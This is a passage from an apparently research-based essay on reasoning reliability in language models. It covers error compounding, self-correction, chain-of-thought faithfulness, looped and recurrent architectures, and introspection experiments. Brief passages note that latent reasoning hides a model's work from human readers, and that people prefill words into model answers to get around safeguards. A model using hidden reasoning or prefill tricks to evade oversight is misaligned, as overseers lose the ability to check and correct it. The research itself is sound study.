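Each written step is also a chance to go wrong. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that this makes autoregressive models fundamentally unreliable. If every token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, then the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the probability is 37%. With 10,000 tokens, it is less than one in 20,000. Better training can lower e, but the probability still falls exponentially with length. LeCun was still calling autoregressive models "doomed" in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

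The algebra is correct, but as Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, it assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from one. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. The third assumption matters most. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a recent version of the argument, explicitly assumes that later tokens can't undo an earlier error.

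Suppose that a model on the right track goes wrong with probability e at each token, and that a model on the wrong track recovers with probability r. The chance of being on the right track after many tokens then settles at

r / (e + r)

If a model has a 0.1% chance of going off track at each token (e = 0.001) and, once off track, a 1% chance of recovering at each token (r = 0.01), its chance of being on track at the end is about 91%, whether it writes 1,000 tokens or a million. A long chain of reasoning will almost certainly contain a mistake, but the model can correct it before reaching the answer. Recovery only has to be frequent relative to error. At the same error rate, being on track 99% of the time would require about a 10% chance of recovering at each token.

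*Faith and Fate* (2023), an early formal treatment of compounding errors, already allowed for a model reaching the right answer despite an error. If the chance of this is c, the paper's lower bound on the failure rate approaches 1 − c, so the bound implies certain failure only if c shrinks to zero.

Even without repair, the formula leaves more room than it seems to. Sinha and colleagues rearrange it to find the length H at which a model with accuracy p at each step still succeeds with probability s:

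H = ln s / ln p

A small error rate can be far too high for a task with well-defined steps. If p, the accuracy per step, rises from 99% to 99.9%, the task length H at which a model has an even chance of success rises from 69 steps to 693. If GPT-5 never repaired anything in the addition task, its score would imply about one error in 10,000 steps, and each step probably takes several tokens. The small models that Feng and colleagues trained also left few errors unrepaired. A correct solution to five equations takes about 500 tokens. At one unrepaired error per 1,000 tokens, the models would have solved only 61% of these problems, but they solved nearly all of them.

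### When errors cause more errors

Independence can also fail in a way that makes matters worse. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes a simple model in which each earlier error raises the risk of the next one. If q is the error rate with a clean record and c measures the influence of past errors, the rate at step t is roughly

q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹

For q = 0.001 and c = 0.002, the error rate would rise more than sevenfold by step 1,000. The paper offers this as an intuition and doesn't estimate q or c from data, but Sinha and colleagues observed the effect. They had models keep a running total, adding one number per turn and answering without written reasoning. Almost all the models got the first turn right, but the accuracy of even the best Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models fell below 50% within 15 turns.

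To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history, so length alone didn't make them fail, but they still did worse as errors increased. A model that has learned to continue text plausibly may continue a history full of mistakes by making more.

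The Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, weakens a model's tendency to continue whatever is in its context. They also found that these models didn't refer back to their earlier answers, and that deleting the history helped ordinary models too. The experiment is good evidence that errors needn't spread, but it doesn't show that the models recognised and repaired them.

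### Whether models can correct themselves

Early evidence on whether models could repair their own reasoning was discouraging. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had models answer a question, review the answer, and then answer again, with no outside information about whether they had been right. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a test of common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

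When a verifier (an external check on whether an answer is right) stopped the process at the first right answer, GPT-4 improved to 97.5% on the maths problems. The models could evidently produce better answers on another attempt, but they couldn't tell which answers needed one. GPT-3.5 kept its original answer to most maths problems, and when it changed one, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one.

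Reviewing its own answers is a hard test for an accurate model, because it has few errors to fix and many right answers it could change. GPT-4 began with only 4.5% of its answers wrong. Even if it had fixed them all, changing 4.7% of its right answers to wrong ones would have cancelled the gain. The sample was also small. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4 200 maths problems, so the first drop in accuracy amounts to eight problems. Still, accuracy fell for every model they tested and with several different review instructions.

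Huang and colleagues had several copies of a GPT-3.5 model debate maths problems, and accuracy reached 83% with nine responses per problem, but taking the most common of nine independent answers gave 88.2%. Debate did improve on a single answer, apparently because the extra computation pooled several attempts rather than because the copies found one another's mistakes.

Training a model to notice errors as it works is different from asking a trained model to review a finished answer. Plain text prediction gives a model little practice in recovering from its own errors, because most training text was written by someone else. Adding mistakes to the training data isn't enough either. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), models trained on planted errors didn't learn to correct their own, even when the planted errors covered the plausible ones.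 Reinforcement learning exposes a model to mistakes it actually makes and rewards it if it still reaches the right answer.

Under this kind of training, self-correction can develop without anyone writing examples of it. *FAPO* (2025), which introduces a training method that penalises flawed reasoning, found that models relied on self-correction early in training. With the new method, they later shifted towards shorter solutions that were correct throughout. A well-trained model may therefore correct itself less often because it makes fewer mistakes. In the formula for recovery, training can raise r at first and then lower e.

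Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably create the ability to self-correct from nothing. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tested models that reasoned poorly in Korean. After training, the researchers showed the models their own incorrect solutions to 100 problems from each of two maths tests. The training had not produced real self-correction in Korean or effectively improved the models' reasoning. A model may have to understand a subject fairly well before it can recognise its own mistakes.

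Other results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, a benchmark covering common sense, mathematics and programming, found that correction methods can improve accuracy. But some of those methods use outside feedback or further training, so this doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) cites earlier findings that models can repair an error if told where it is, but have difficulty finding the first one. Reasoning models also struggled to recover when the beginning of their reasoning was misleading.

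*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) gives an example of Vision-R1, a model that reasons about images, repairing its reasoning. The researchers began that reasoning with a false statement that a boat was far from some potted plants. The model accepted this at first, then noticed an inconsistency and concluded that the boat was next to the plants. Such corrections were only occasional and often relied more on general knowledge than on the image.

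LeCun's formula therefore describes current reasoning models poorly, since their errors aren't independent and they repair at least some of them. But these experiments don't show that the models are reliable in general. Recovery evidently varies with the task and the kind of error, and a model that can't recognise a particular mistake may repeat it however long it writes.

LeCun also objects that a model spends the same amount of computation on every token, whether the question is easy or impossible. In the 2024 interview, he expected future systems to devote more effort to harder problems, but thought their design would be very different from that of autoregressive models. Reasoning models have since met part of this objection, though they are still autoregressive. They spend a fixed amount of computation per token, but can write more tokens when a problem is hard.

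### Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

A model could write sensible steps and still get its answer some other way. Researchers test for this by altering the steps and checking whether the answer changes. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) replaced single steps with text of the same length from another problem. Replacing steps that an earlier test had marked as dispensable changed accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from chance. Replacing neighbouring or randomly chosen steps reduced accuracy by about two points. Some steps apparently had no effect on the answer, and even those that did were rarely decisive on their own.

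A model may use a written step even if it can reach the right answer without it, and one reason is that other steps may repeat the same information. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), researchers deleted single steps or replaced them with filler, a paraphrase or an averaged state. The models could often recover the right answer from the remaining steps, even when the altered step was important. The changes still altered the models' internal states at later steps, and deletion and filler generally had a larger effect than a paraphrase.

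*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts one reasoning step and deletes everything after it, so the model can't rely on later steps that repeat the correct information. The researchers vary which step they corrupt to find where the written reasoning most influences the answer. They include only problems the model originally solved, so that they don't mistake ordinary failures for effects of the corruption.

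A model should depend most on its written reasoning when a task is too long to finish silently. In Sinha and colleagues' addition task, for example, the models could add only a few numbers without writing. On easier problems, the model may know the answer before it starts to write, and the text may be closer to an explanation than a calculation. The relation between internal and written work also seems flexible. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found that Claude's arithmetic was more robust to the loss of its J-space when it wrote out the steps.

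If the answer doesn't change, the model may have ignored the altered text or read it and corrected it. The transplant that He and Wu used on workspaces suggests a more precise test. In the cup game, an experimenter could change the ball's written position after the third swap from 5 to 2. If the model relies on what it wrote, its final answer will be cup 2. If it answers 3, it has either ignored the false position or corrected it. With only five swaps, it could have recomputed the answer in one pass. With hundreds, it probably couldn't, so a right answer would suggest that it had corrected the false position. The experimenter could then check whether the model had gone back over the earlier swaps in writing.

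## Models that feed hidden states back into themselves

When a model writes "Hay" and reads it back, the first layer receives the word but not the rest of the hidden state that produced it. Researchers have tried to avoid this loss by feeding hidden vectors directly back into the network. A looped transformer does this within a single token, by running the same layers several times before it predicts the next word. Latent feedback does it between tokens, by passing a hidden vector as input to the next step.

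### Loops within a token and feedback between tokens

The Universal Transformer, which Dehghani and colleagues introduced in 2018, was an early looped model. It applies one block of layers repeatedly, so its depth doesn't depend on its number of parameters. Two later models applied the idea at the scale of small commercial language models. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers encode the text, four layers run repeatedly, and two more make the prediction. With 32 loops, these eight layers give an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Ouro, which loops its entire stack of layers. The larger version has 2.6 billion parameters and runs 48 layers four times.

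Latent feedback also predates its recent popularity. The Feedback Transformer (Fan and colleagues, 2020) merges the states of all layers at each position into one memory vector, which every layer can read at later positions. Layer 5 can then use what layer 20 computed one position earlier. Coconut (Hao and colleagues, 2024) uses the last layer's hidden state as the next input, in place of a written token. With GPT-2, Coconut solved 34.1% of the GSM8K maths problems, compared with 42.9% for written reasoning and 16.5% for answering immediately. On a logic test that required searching among several possible chains of reasoning, it scored 97.0%, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning. A vector can keep several candidate steps open at a point where a written word would usually commit the model to one.

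Models with feedback between tokens are slow to train. An ordinary transformer can process every position of a training text at once, because the whole text is known in advance. If the input at position 1,000 includes the hidden state from position 999, the model has to work through the positions in order. A looped transformer avoids this, because all positions can go through the first loop together, then the second, and so on.

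The two designs can also be combined. Huginn normally begins each token from a random state. When Geiping and colleagues began each token from the previous token's final state instead, Huginn needed one or two fewer loops to settle, without any extra training.

### How a loop settles on a state

Each loop computes a new state from the old one and the encoded text:

h(k+1) = f(h(k), x)

h(k) is the state after k loops, x is the encoded text and f is the repeated block of layers. If f always shrinks the distance between any two states by at least a constant factor, the loop converges to a fixed point h\*, where h\* = f(h\*, x).

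A one-number example shows why the input has to enter at every step. Let f(h, x) = h/2 + x, with x = 3. Starting from 0, the state goes to 3, 4.5 and 5.25, and approaches 6. It also approaches 6 when it starts from 100, so the result depends on the input and not on the starting point. If x entered only once, as the starting value, the rule would be h/2 and the state would shrink to zero whatever the input, so the result would hold no information about x. Geiping and colleagues compare their design to gradient descent, which also has to use the data at every step to find the best fit.

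Huginn's training doesn't force its state to converge, but for many tokens the state settles at a fixed point. For others, such as a number in a maths problem, it moves in an orbit, and for a few it drifts steadily in one direction, which the model could use to count loops. Different random starting states led to similar paths.

The number of useful loops depends on how much context the model has to use. On a test of school science questions, Huginn's accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained no worked examples. With one example it levelled off after about 20 loops, and with 25 to 50 examples, after 32. This is some of the best evidence that looping helps a model use what it has read, although it comes from one model and one test.

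### Why training through many loops is costly

To train a loop, the software has to work out how each pass affected the final error. The influence of the first state on the last is a product of Jacobians, one for each loop:

∂h(T)/∂h(0) = ∂h(T)/∂h(T−1) × … × ∂h(1)/∂h(0)

Training through many loops tends either to lose the signal from early loops or to become unstable, because the effects of the loops compound. If each loop shrinks a small change by 10%, only 3% of it remains after 32 loops, and if each loop enlarges it by 10%, it grows 21-fold. The software also has to store the intermediate results of every loop it trains through.

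A common remedy, truncated backpropagation, sends the training signal through only the last few loops. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Truncate or Not?* that the backward pass through a loop takes twice as much compute as the forward pass. With 32 loops, training through all of them therefore takes 32 + 64 = 96 units of compute, while training through only the last eight, as Huginn does, takes 32 + 16 = 48. Truncation saves compute but biases the signal, because the early loops get no direct correction. Across nearly 600 training runs, Xiong and colleagues found that a designer who can choose the number of loops should run fewer and train through all of them.

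Both large looped models had problems during training. In Huginn's first training run, the hidden states of all the tokens became identical. In the second, the model learned to ignore the incoming state, so 32 loops were no better than one. The third run succeeded after changes that included rearranged normalisation steps and a much lower learning rate. Ouro began training with eight loops, but its error spiked, so Zhu and colleagues reduced the number to four.

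### Equal size and equal cost

Looped models do well against ordinary models with the same number of parameters, but they use more computation. After 180 billion tokens of training, Huginn solved about 9% to 10% of GSM8K problems, while an otherwise identical model that ran the core only once solved about 2%. Huginn used far more computation per token in training, close to that of an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters.

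Ouro's results are harder to interpret. The 2.6-billion-parameter version scored 90.85 on MATH500, a set of competition math problems, while Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 62.30. Qwen3 did better on HumanEval, a programming test, scoring 84.8 to Ouro's 78.7. Ouro uses each parameter four times, so its computation per token is closer to that of a 10-billion-parameter model. But it trained on only 7.7 trillion tokens, compared with Qwen3's 36 trillion. The training texts also differed, and Ouro's included many worked answers, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the loop contributed.

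Smaller experiments by Zhu and colleagues separate the effects better. Looped and ordinary models trained to memorise invented biographies both stored about two bits per parameter, so looping did not help a model hold more facts. It did help models combine them. In another task, models had to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions, modulo 23, without writing out any steps. The first four models below do the same amount of computation.

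| Model | Accuracy with 10 operations | Accuracy with 24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 12 different layers | 93.6% | 34.8% |
| 6 layers, run twice | 93.4% | 35.1% |
| 3 layers, run four times | 97.9% | 92.2% |
| 2 layers, run six times | 98.1% | 78.0% |
| 3 layers, run once | 75.4% | 11.0% |

Results for looped models are less favourable when the task is predicting ordinary text. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models in which looped and ordinary versions ran the same number of layers. They estimated that running a block r times is as useful as having r^0.46 separate blocks. Four loops are therefore as useful as about 1.9 blocks but take as much computation as four. A looped model with 410 million parameters matched an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as one with a billion. Xiong and colleagues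 also found that ordinary models make the best use of computation, though models with two loops came close. A looped model with 344 million parameters slightly outperformed an ordinary one with 471 million, using 8% more computation.

In these comparisons, a looped model that has to match an ordinary one in computation ends up with fewer parameters, and so less room for knowledge. *SMELT* (2026) avoids this by using mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative perceptrons but use only a few for each token, so they can gain parameters with little extra computation. With computation, parameters and cache size closely matched, running the middle half of the layers twice saved 6.8% to 18.0% of training compute in models of up to 54 billion parameters. Three or four passes did worse than two. The benefit was larger for longer texts and for prompts with more examples. On the second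 pass, attention shifted away from the opening tokens, which transformers often attend to regardless of content, and towards more relevant ones.

It is still unclear whether loops help reasoning in particular. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) found that adding depth through loops improved scores on elementary reasoning tasks 1.19 times as much as adding separate layers. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference on maths word problems or elementary reasoning, but their models were small and may have been too weak to show one.

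Running more loops after training hasn't replaced written reasoning either. *Parcae* (2026) reports that the benefit of extra loops levels off predictably. Ouro got worse when it ran more than the four loops it was trained for. Its 2.6-billion-parameter reasoning version scored 76.44 on olympiad problems with four loops and 39.26 with eight. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found that extra loops could not make up for suppressing Huginn's written reasoning on GSM8K. Loops also slow the model down, and *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that a standard key-value cache needs separate entries for every loop. Ouro can avoid much of this extra storage while generating text, because keeping only the last loop's entries barely changed its GSM8K score (from 78.92 to 78.85).

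As of late 2026, there is a good case that looping modestly improves efficiency, usually with two passes. The case for Coconut-style latent feedback is less developed. The scaling studies by Xiong, Schwethelm and their colleagues, like *SMELT*, all concern loops within a token, so they don't measure the benefit of feedback between tokens.

### Tiny recursive networks on ARC puzzles

The boldest claims for recurrence came from much smaller networks. In 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues presented the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has only 27 million parameters. Its brain-inspired design has a slow module that sets the direction and a fast module that works out details. An outer loop feeds the state back so that the network can refine its answer several times. Wang's team tested HRM on ARC puzzles, which show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns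 one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The team reported a score of about 40% on the first version of the puzzles, higher than some large language models at the time.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a competition based on the puzzles, measured a score of 32% on its hidden set. It then removed or replaced parts of the system to find out which ones produced the score. An ordinary transformer of similar size came within about five percentage points of the two-module design, so the hierarchy contributed little. The outer refinement loop mattered much more, especially during training. Most of the ability was specific to the puzzles being tested. On the public set, a version trained only on the example pairs from those puzzles, without the usual additional tasks, scored 31%, compared with 41% for the full version.

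The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau published later in 2025, fits this diagnosis. It drops the hierarchy and uses a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters, which repeatedly updates a hidden state and a draft answer. It reached about 45% on the first version of the puzzles and 8% on the harder second version. Recursion can evidently make a tiny network good at a narrow kind of problem. But neither network can hold a conversation or answer a factual question, so carrying a hidden state forward in a loop is far from sufficient for general intelligence.

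### Looking for a workspace inside the loop

Scores can't show whether a looped model has anything like the workspace that Anthropic found in Claude. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) tested this directly with the J-lens, which finds states that make a model more likely to output particular words. They treated each pass through a layer as a separate layer, so Ouro had 192 layers and Huginn, with 16 loops, had 68. They then repeated Anthropic's experiments on both models and on Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer with 64 layers.

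A lens fitted for Ouro's final output showed mostly punctuation in the first three loops. Meaningful content appeared when Wang and Reid fitted a separate lens for the end of each loop. On a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, the first loop contained words such as "boots" and "footwear". "Italy" appeared in the second loop and stayed through the fourth. For 47 + 38, "eighty" was readable at the end of the second loop, but the full answer settled only in the fourth.

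Ouro seems to rebuild this content in every loop. The lens could detect "Italy" in both the second and the third loop, but the average linear map between the two loops did not transfer it. Wang and Reid attribute this to training, which requires Ouro to predict the next word at the end of every loop. Each loop therefore converts its results into a form close to words, and the next loop has to encode them again. A linear map could miss a more complicated transfer, so experiments that change the states provide stronger evidence.

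In Anthropic's test of broadcast, researchers swap one concept for another and check whether the answer changes to match. The swap worked in 40% of trials on Claude and 42% on Qwen. On Ouro, it worked in 38% of trials when Wang and Reid maintained it through loops two, three and four, but in only 21% when they made it in loop two alone. In the failed trials, the later loops undid the swap. The new answer rose to a median rank of 7 by the end of the second loop, then fell to 44 by the end of the fourth, while the original answer returned to first place.

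Ouro can evidently restore one missing concept from the text and the remaining state, but not most of the workspace. When Wang and Reid removed a single concept from loop two, all 42 of Ouro's correct answers stayed correct. Removing the ten directions that best described the state left only six correct. Removing ten random directions left 37 correct, even when Wang and Reid did so in every loop they edited.

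Huginn keeps its content readable for longer. When it was given a sentence about the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" appeared in its state by the second or third loop and remained there through all 16. This looks like the sustained activity that the theory describes in the brain. To test whether the state was storing the word, Wang and Reid cut off the encoded text from the eighth loop onward. The answer's median rank fell from 11 to 2,749 within one loop, and soon to about 40,000, which is no better than chance.

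Cutting off the input might have broken the model, because it had never run without input in training. Wang and Reid avoided this problem in a second experiment by replacing the encoded text with that of a sentence that differed by one word, without changing the state. Huginn switched to the new sentence's answer in all 30 tests, even when only the last few loops received the new text. Its memory of the old answer faded within about two loops, so it was recomputing "Tokyo" from the text at each loop.

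The models also differed in what they could name. When Wang and Reid swapped the concept Huginn was about to name for another, the replacement appeared among its top five words in 124 of 126 trials. But when they injected a concept that Huginn had not been processing and asked about it, none of the 97 concepts reached its top 100. Ouro ranked the injected concept first in 31% of trials, and Qwen never did.

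Wang and Reid link Ouro's success to its training, which makes it predict words after each loop. They tested only one model of each kind, so they couldn't separate the effect of this training from differences in architecture, size and data. Such training also can't be a general requirement, because Claude could often name injected concepts in Anthropic's experiment, and some models with a different sort of recurrence do so even more reliably.

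### A state that lasts from word to word

Mamba models carry a state forward through the text. Each layer has a memory of fixed size and updates it at every token:

s(t) = A s(t−1) + B x(t)

Here s is the memory and x is the layer's input. The model computes A and B partly from the current token, so what it keeps in memory can depend on that token. Mamba's memory persists from one token to the next, but unlike Coconut, Mamba doesn't send results from high layers back to low ones.

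*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026), by the same researchers, applied the J-lens to this memory as well as to the residual stream. One prompt asked Mamba-2 what the state containing the Space Needle borders to the north. The prompt didn't include the word "Seattle", but by the end of "Needle" the city was readable in both the memory and the residual stream. As the model read "its northern border", Seattle dropped out of the top 100 at every layer of the residual stream, but it stayed in first place in one middle layer's memory until the end of the prompt.

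Concepts didn't always persist in this way. In a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" never became readable in the memory, yet Mamba-2 gave the right answer. Still, in all four Mamba models, reading the memory and the residual stream together recovered intermediate concepts better than reading the residual stream alone on at least five of six types of task. While three of these models read a list of 80 words, the lens could recover about six to eight earlier words from their memory, compared with 0.7 from Qwen's residual stream. This comparison doesn't measure total memory, because Qwen can also look words up in its cache, which the lens doesn't read.

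Some models readily named concepts injected into their memory. Mamba-3 named 49 of 101, and Nemotron 3.5, an NVIDIA model that combines Mamba layers with attention, named 93 of 99. Mamba-1 named none. The prompt included the start of an answer that assumed there was something to report, so the test shows that some models could access the injected content, but not that they would detect it spontaneously.

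Using a concept in further reasoning was much harder. When Wang and Reid swapped the intermediate concept in two-hop questions, the three main Mamba models gave the answer that matched the new concept in only 6 or 7 of 90 trials. Limited ability explains part of this, since the models had answered only 20 to 27 of the questions correctly before the swap. A stronger steering method often made a model say the new concept itself. For example, when asked for a scientist's first name after an edit from Einstein to Newton, such a model would say "Newton" instead of "Isaac". A model can therefore retain a concept and say it without being able to use it in the next step of reasoning, which is a failure of broadcast by the standards of global workspace theory.

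### What recurrence adds to depth

The clearest advantage of a loop is that every step can use everything in the repeated layers. If a fact is stored there, the model can use it in either step of a two-hop question. Small transformers trained on such questions improved for the same reason when their lower and upper halves shared weights. An ordinary model can get the same result by storing the fact twice, but it needs extra parameters and the right training examples. Reusing the same layers would explain why loops helped so much with nested arithmetic, where every step uses the same rules, and so little with storing facts.

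A loop also lets a model vary its depth. In principle this matters because a model with a fixed number of layers can't follow the ball under the cups for an unlimited number of swaps. A model that always runs four loops has the same limit, because its depth is also fixed. To avoid the limit, a model has to run more loops as the problem grows, but current models either stop improving or get worse when they run for much longer than in training.

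Recurrence has done less to make these models resemble the brain. Ouro and Huginn both have something like a workspace, but so does Qwen, which has no loop. Wang and Reid found that the looped models showed ignition less clearly than Qwen, which suggests that loops aren't responsible for it. As they gradually blended one concept into another, Qwen's state switched within about 10% of the range, while Ouro's took 55% and Huginn showed no sharp switch. Further training on reasoning narrowed Ouro's transition to 20%, with no change to the loop.

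Feeding hidden states back into a model makes it harder to check how the model reached its answer. People can read a chain of thought, even if it doesn't always reflect the real computation, but they can't read a sequence of vectors. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* looked for intermediate steps in Huginn's states and found little evidence of an orderly chain, but didn't rule one out. The J-lens recovers more, but only as separate words, and it misses anything a model holds but isn't currently using to choose its words. A looped model can still write out its reasoning, as Ouro's reasoning versions do, but less of that reasoning appears in the text as the model does more of it inside the loop.

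## Models that report on their own internal states

A looped model computes with its own hidden states, but it doesn't have to represent them as states of itself. A stronger self-reading loop would let a model examine its activations and describe them, as a person might notice that their attention has wandered and reread the page. The idea that intelligence depends on something like this owes much to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter.

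### Strange loops

In his 2007 book *I Am a Strange Loop*, Hofstadter argues that a self arises when a system comes to model itself. His main example is a proof by the logician Kurt Gödel, who gave every formula of arithmetic a code number so that statements about numbers could double as statements about formulas. Gödel then constructed a formula that in effect asserts that it cannot be proved. According to Hofstadter, a brain similarly builds symbols for the things a person encounters, including one for that person. This symbol influences what the person does, the person perceives the results, and those perceptions revise the symbol. After years of this feedback, the person takes the symbol to be an "I".

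This is a theory of selfhood, but many readers of Hofstadter's earlier work took self-reference to be the secret of intelligence as well. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was one of them, and in *LLMs and self-referentiality* (2026) he argues that language models have refuted the idea. Developers didn't have to build self-reference into the network, the chips or the training, yet the models can discuss themselves and Gödel's theorem better than most people can. Aaronson thinks this ability came with the ability to discuss everything else, just as a computer can run programs that take their own code as input even though nobody had to add that ability. A model also reads back each token it writes, but he calls this mere dynamical feedback and doesn't count it as self-reference.

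*Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* quotes Hofstadter as saying he would never have expected deep thinking from a network whose neurons fire in only one direction. One reader replied that a transformer behaves like a recurrent network once it reads its own output.

Aaronson's argument about what designers have to build is persuasive, but it leaves open whether a strange loop forms during training. He acknowledges that a follower of Hofstadter could say one does. A model can also talk about itself without examining itself. It can explain how transformers work because it has read about them, just as a person can describe the liver without being able to feel what their own is doing.

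### Telling a report from a guess

A convincing self-description is therefore weak evidence. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for counting a model's description of its internal state as introspective:

1. The description is accurate.
2. It depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
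3. This influence is internal and doesn't pass through text that the model has already written.
4. The model registers a fact about its state before reporting it, and doesn't just turn an impulse to say a word into that word.

A model's statement that it is a transformer may meet the first condition but fail the second, because the model would produce the same statement whatever was happening inside it. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, discuss a model that correctly inferred its own temperature (the randomness setting). They accept this inference as a minimal case of introspection, but it would fail Lindsey's third condition if the model inferred the temperature from how odd its own sentences were. They do not count another model's account of how it wrote a creative piece as introspection.

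Researchers can distinguish a report from a plausible guess by changing the model's internal state while keeping the text the same. A guess based on the text would not track the change, so if the model's description does, the state must have helped cause that description. The fourth condition is harder to test, and Lindsey offers only indirect evidence for it.

### Predicting its own answers

In an earlier study, *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model knows things about itself that an outside observer can't learn from examples. They asked models about their own answers to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model might have to say what the second letter of its answer would be if it were asked for the next animal in a sequence. The models had to respond without written reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned each model on facts about its own behaviour and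 a second model on the same kind of facts about the first. They then compared the two on datasets that neither had practised on.

| Model to predict | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the advantage. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour didn't close the gap, because its accuracy levelled off at 35.2%. GPT-4o's predictions about itself also changed when its behaviour did. After Binder and colleagues altered its behaviour by fine-tuning it on answers from Claude, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%, although the new training included no questions about itself. GPT-3.5, the weakest model,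 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Given "Near the summits of Mount", a model might work out that it would continue with "Fuji", then pick out the second letter, "u". This is a two-hop question answered within one forward pass. Self-simulation would explain why the models failed when the imagined answer was long, such as when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write. It would also make the result less remarkable, since a calculator can "predict" its answer to 7 × 8 by working it out and doesn't need a representation of its own state.

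A model could also predict itself better than another model can because the two have different training data or biases, as *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out. Lindsey cites work by Song and colleagues in which models were better at predicting models similar to themselves, but had no further advantage in predicting themselves. A later benchmark, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), is designed to exclude such explanations. It still finds that leading models have privileged access to their own behaviour, but the skill doesn't transfer easily between tasks.

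### Noticing an implanted concept

Lindsey's own experiments change the state directly. Lindsey built a vector v for each concept from Claude's activity, in much the same way as in the J-space experiments. Adding this vector to the residual stream h at one layer gives

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. The concept enters the model's processing, but the word doesn't appear in its text. The prompt explained that a researcher might inject thoughts and asked Claude whether it detected one. To count as a success, the response had to be coherent, report an injection, name the right concept, and report the injection before mentioning the concept. The last requirement excludes cases in which the model reads the answer off its own text. In one trial, Claude denied noticing anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheatres.

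Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. No production model gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. The injections didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the result. The ability depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, two of 50 responses suggested that it had recognised the injection.

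Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the nine production models in the study, did best. Among the others, success didn't closely follow capability. Base models gave so many false alarms that none did better than chance. Versions of Claude trained to minimise refusals varied a lot, and some also gave many false alarms.

In another experiment, Claude seemed to use its earlier states without being asked to introspect. Lindsey inserted an irrelevant word, such as "bread", as Claude's answer and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually said it was an accident. If Lindsey had injected the concept of bread into Claude's activations before that word, Claude was more likely to accept the word as its own, and it made up a reason for having thought of bread. Injecting the concept after the word didn't have this effect. Claude therefore seems to check its earlier state to tell its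 own words from inserted ones. This is useful in practice because people insert words into a model's answers to get around its safeguards.

### What the models detect

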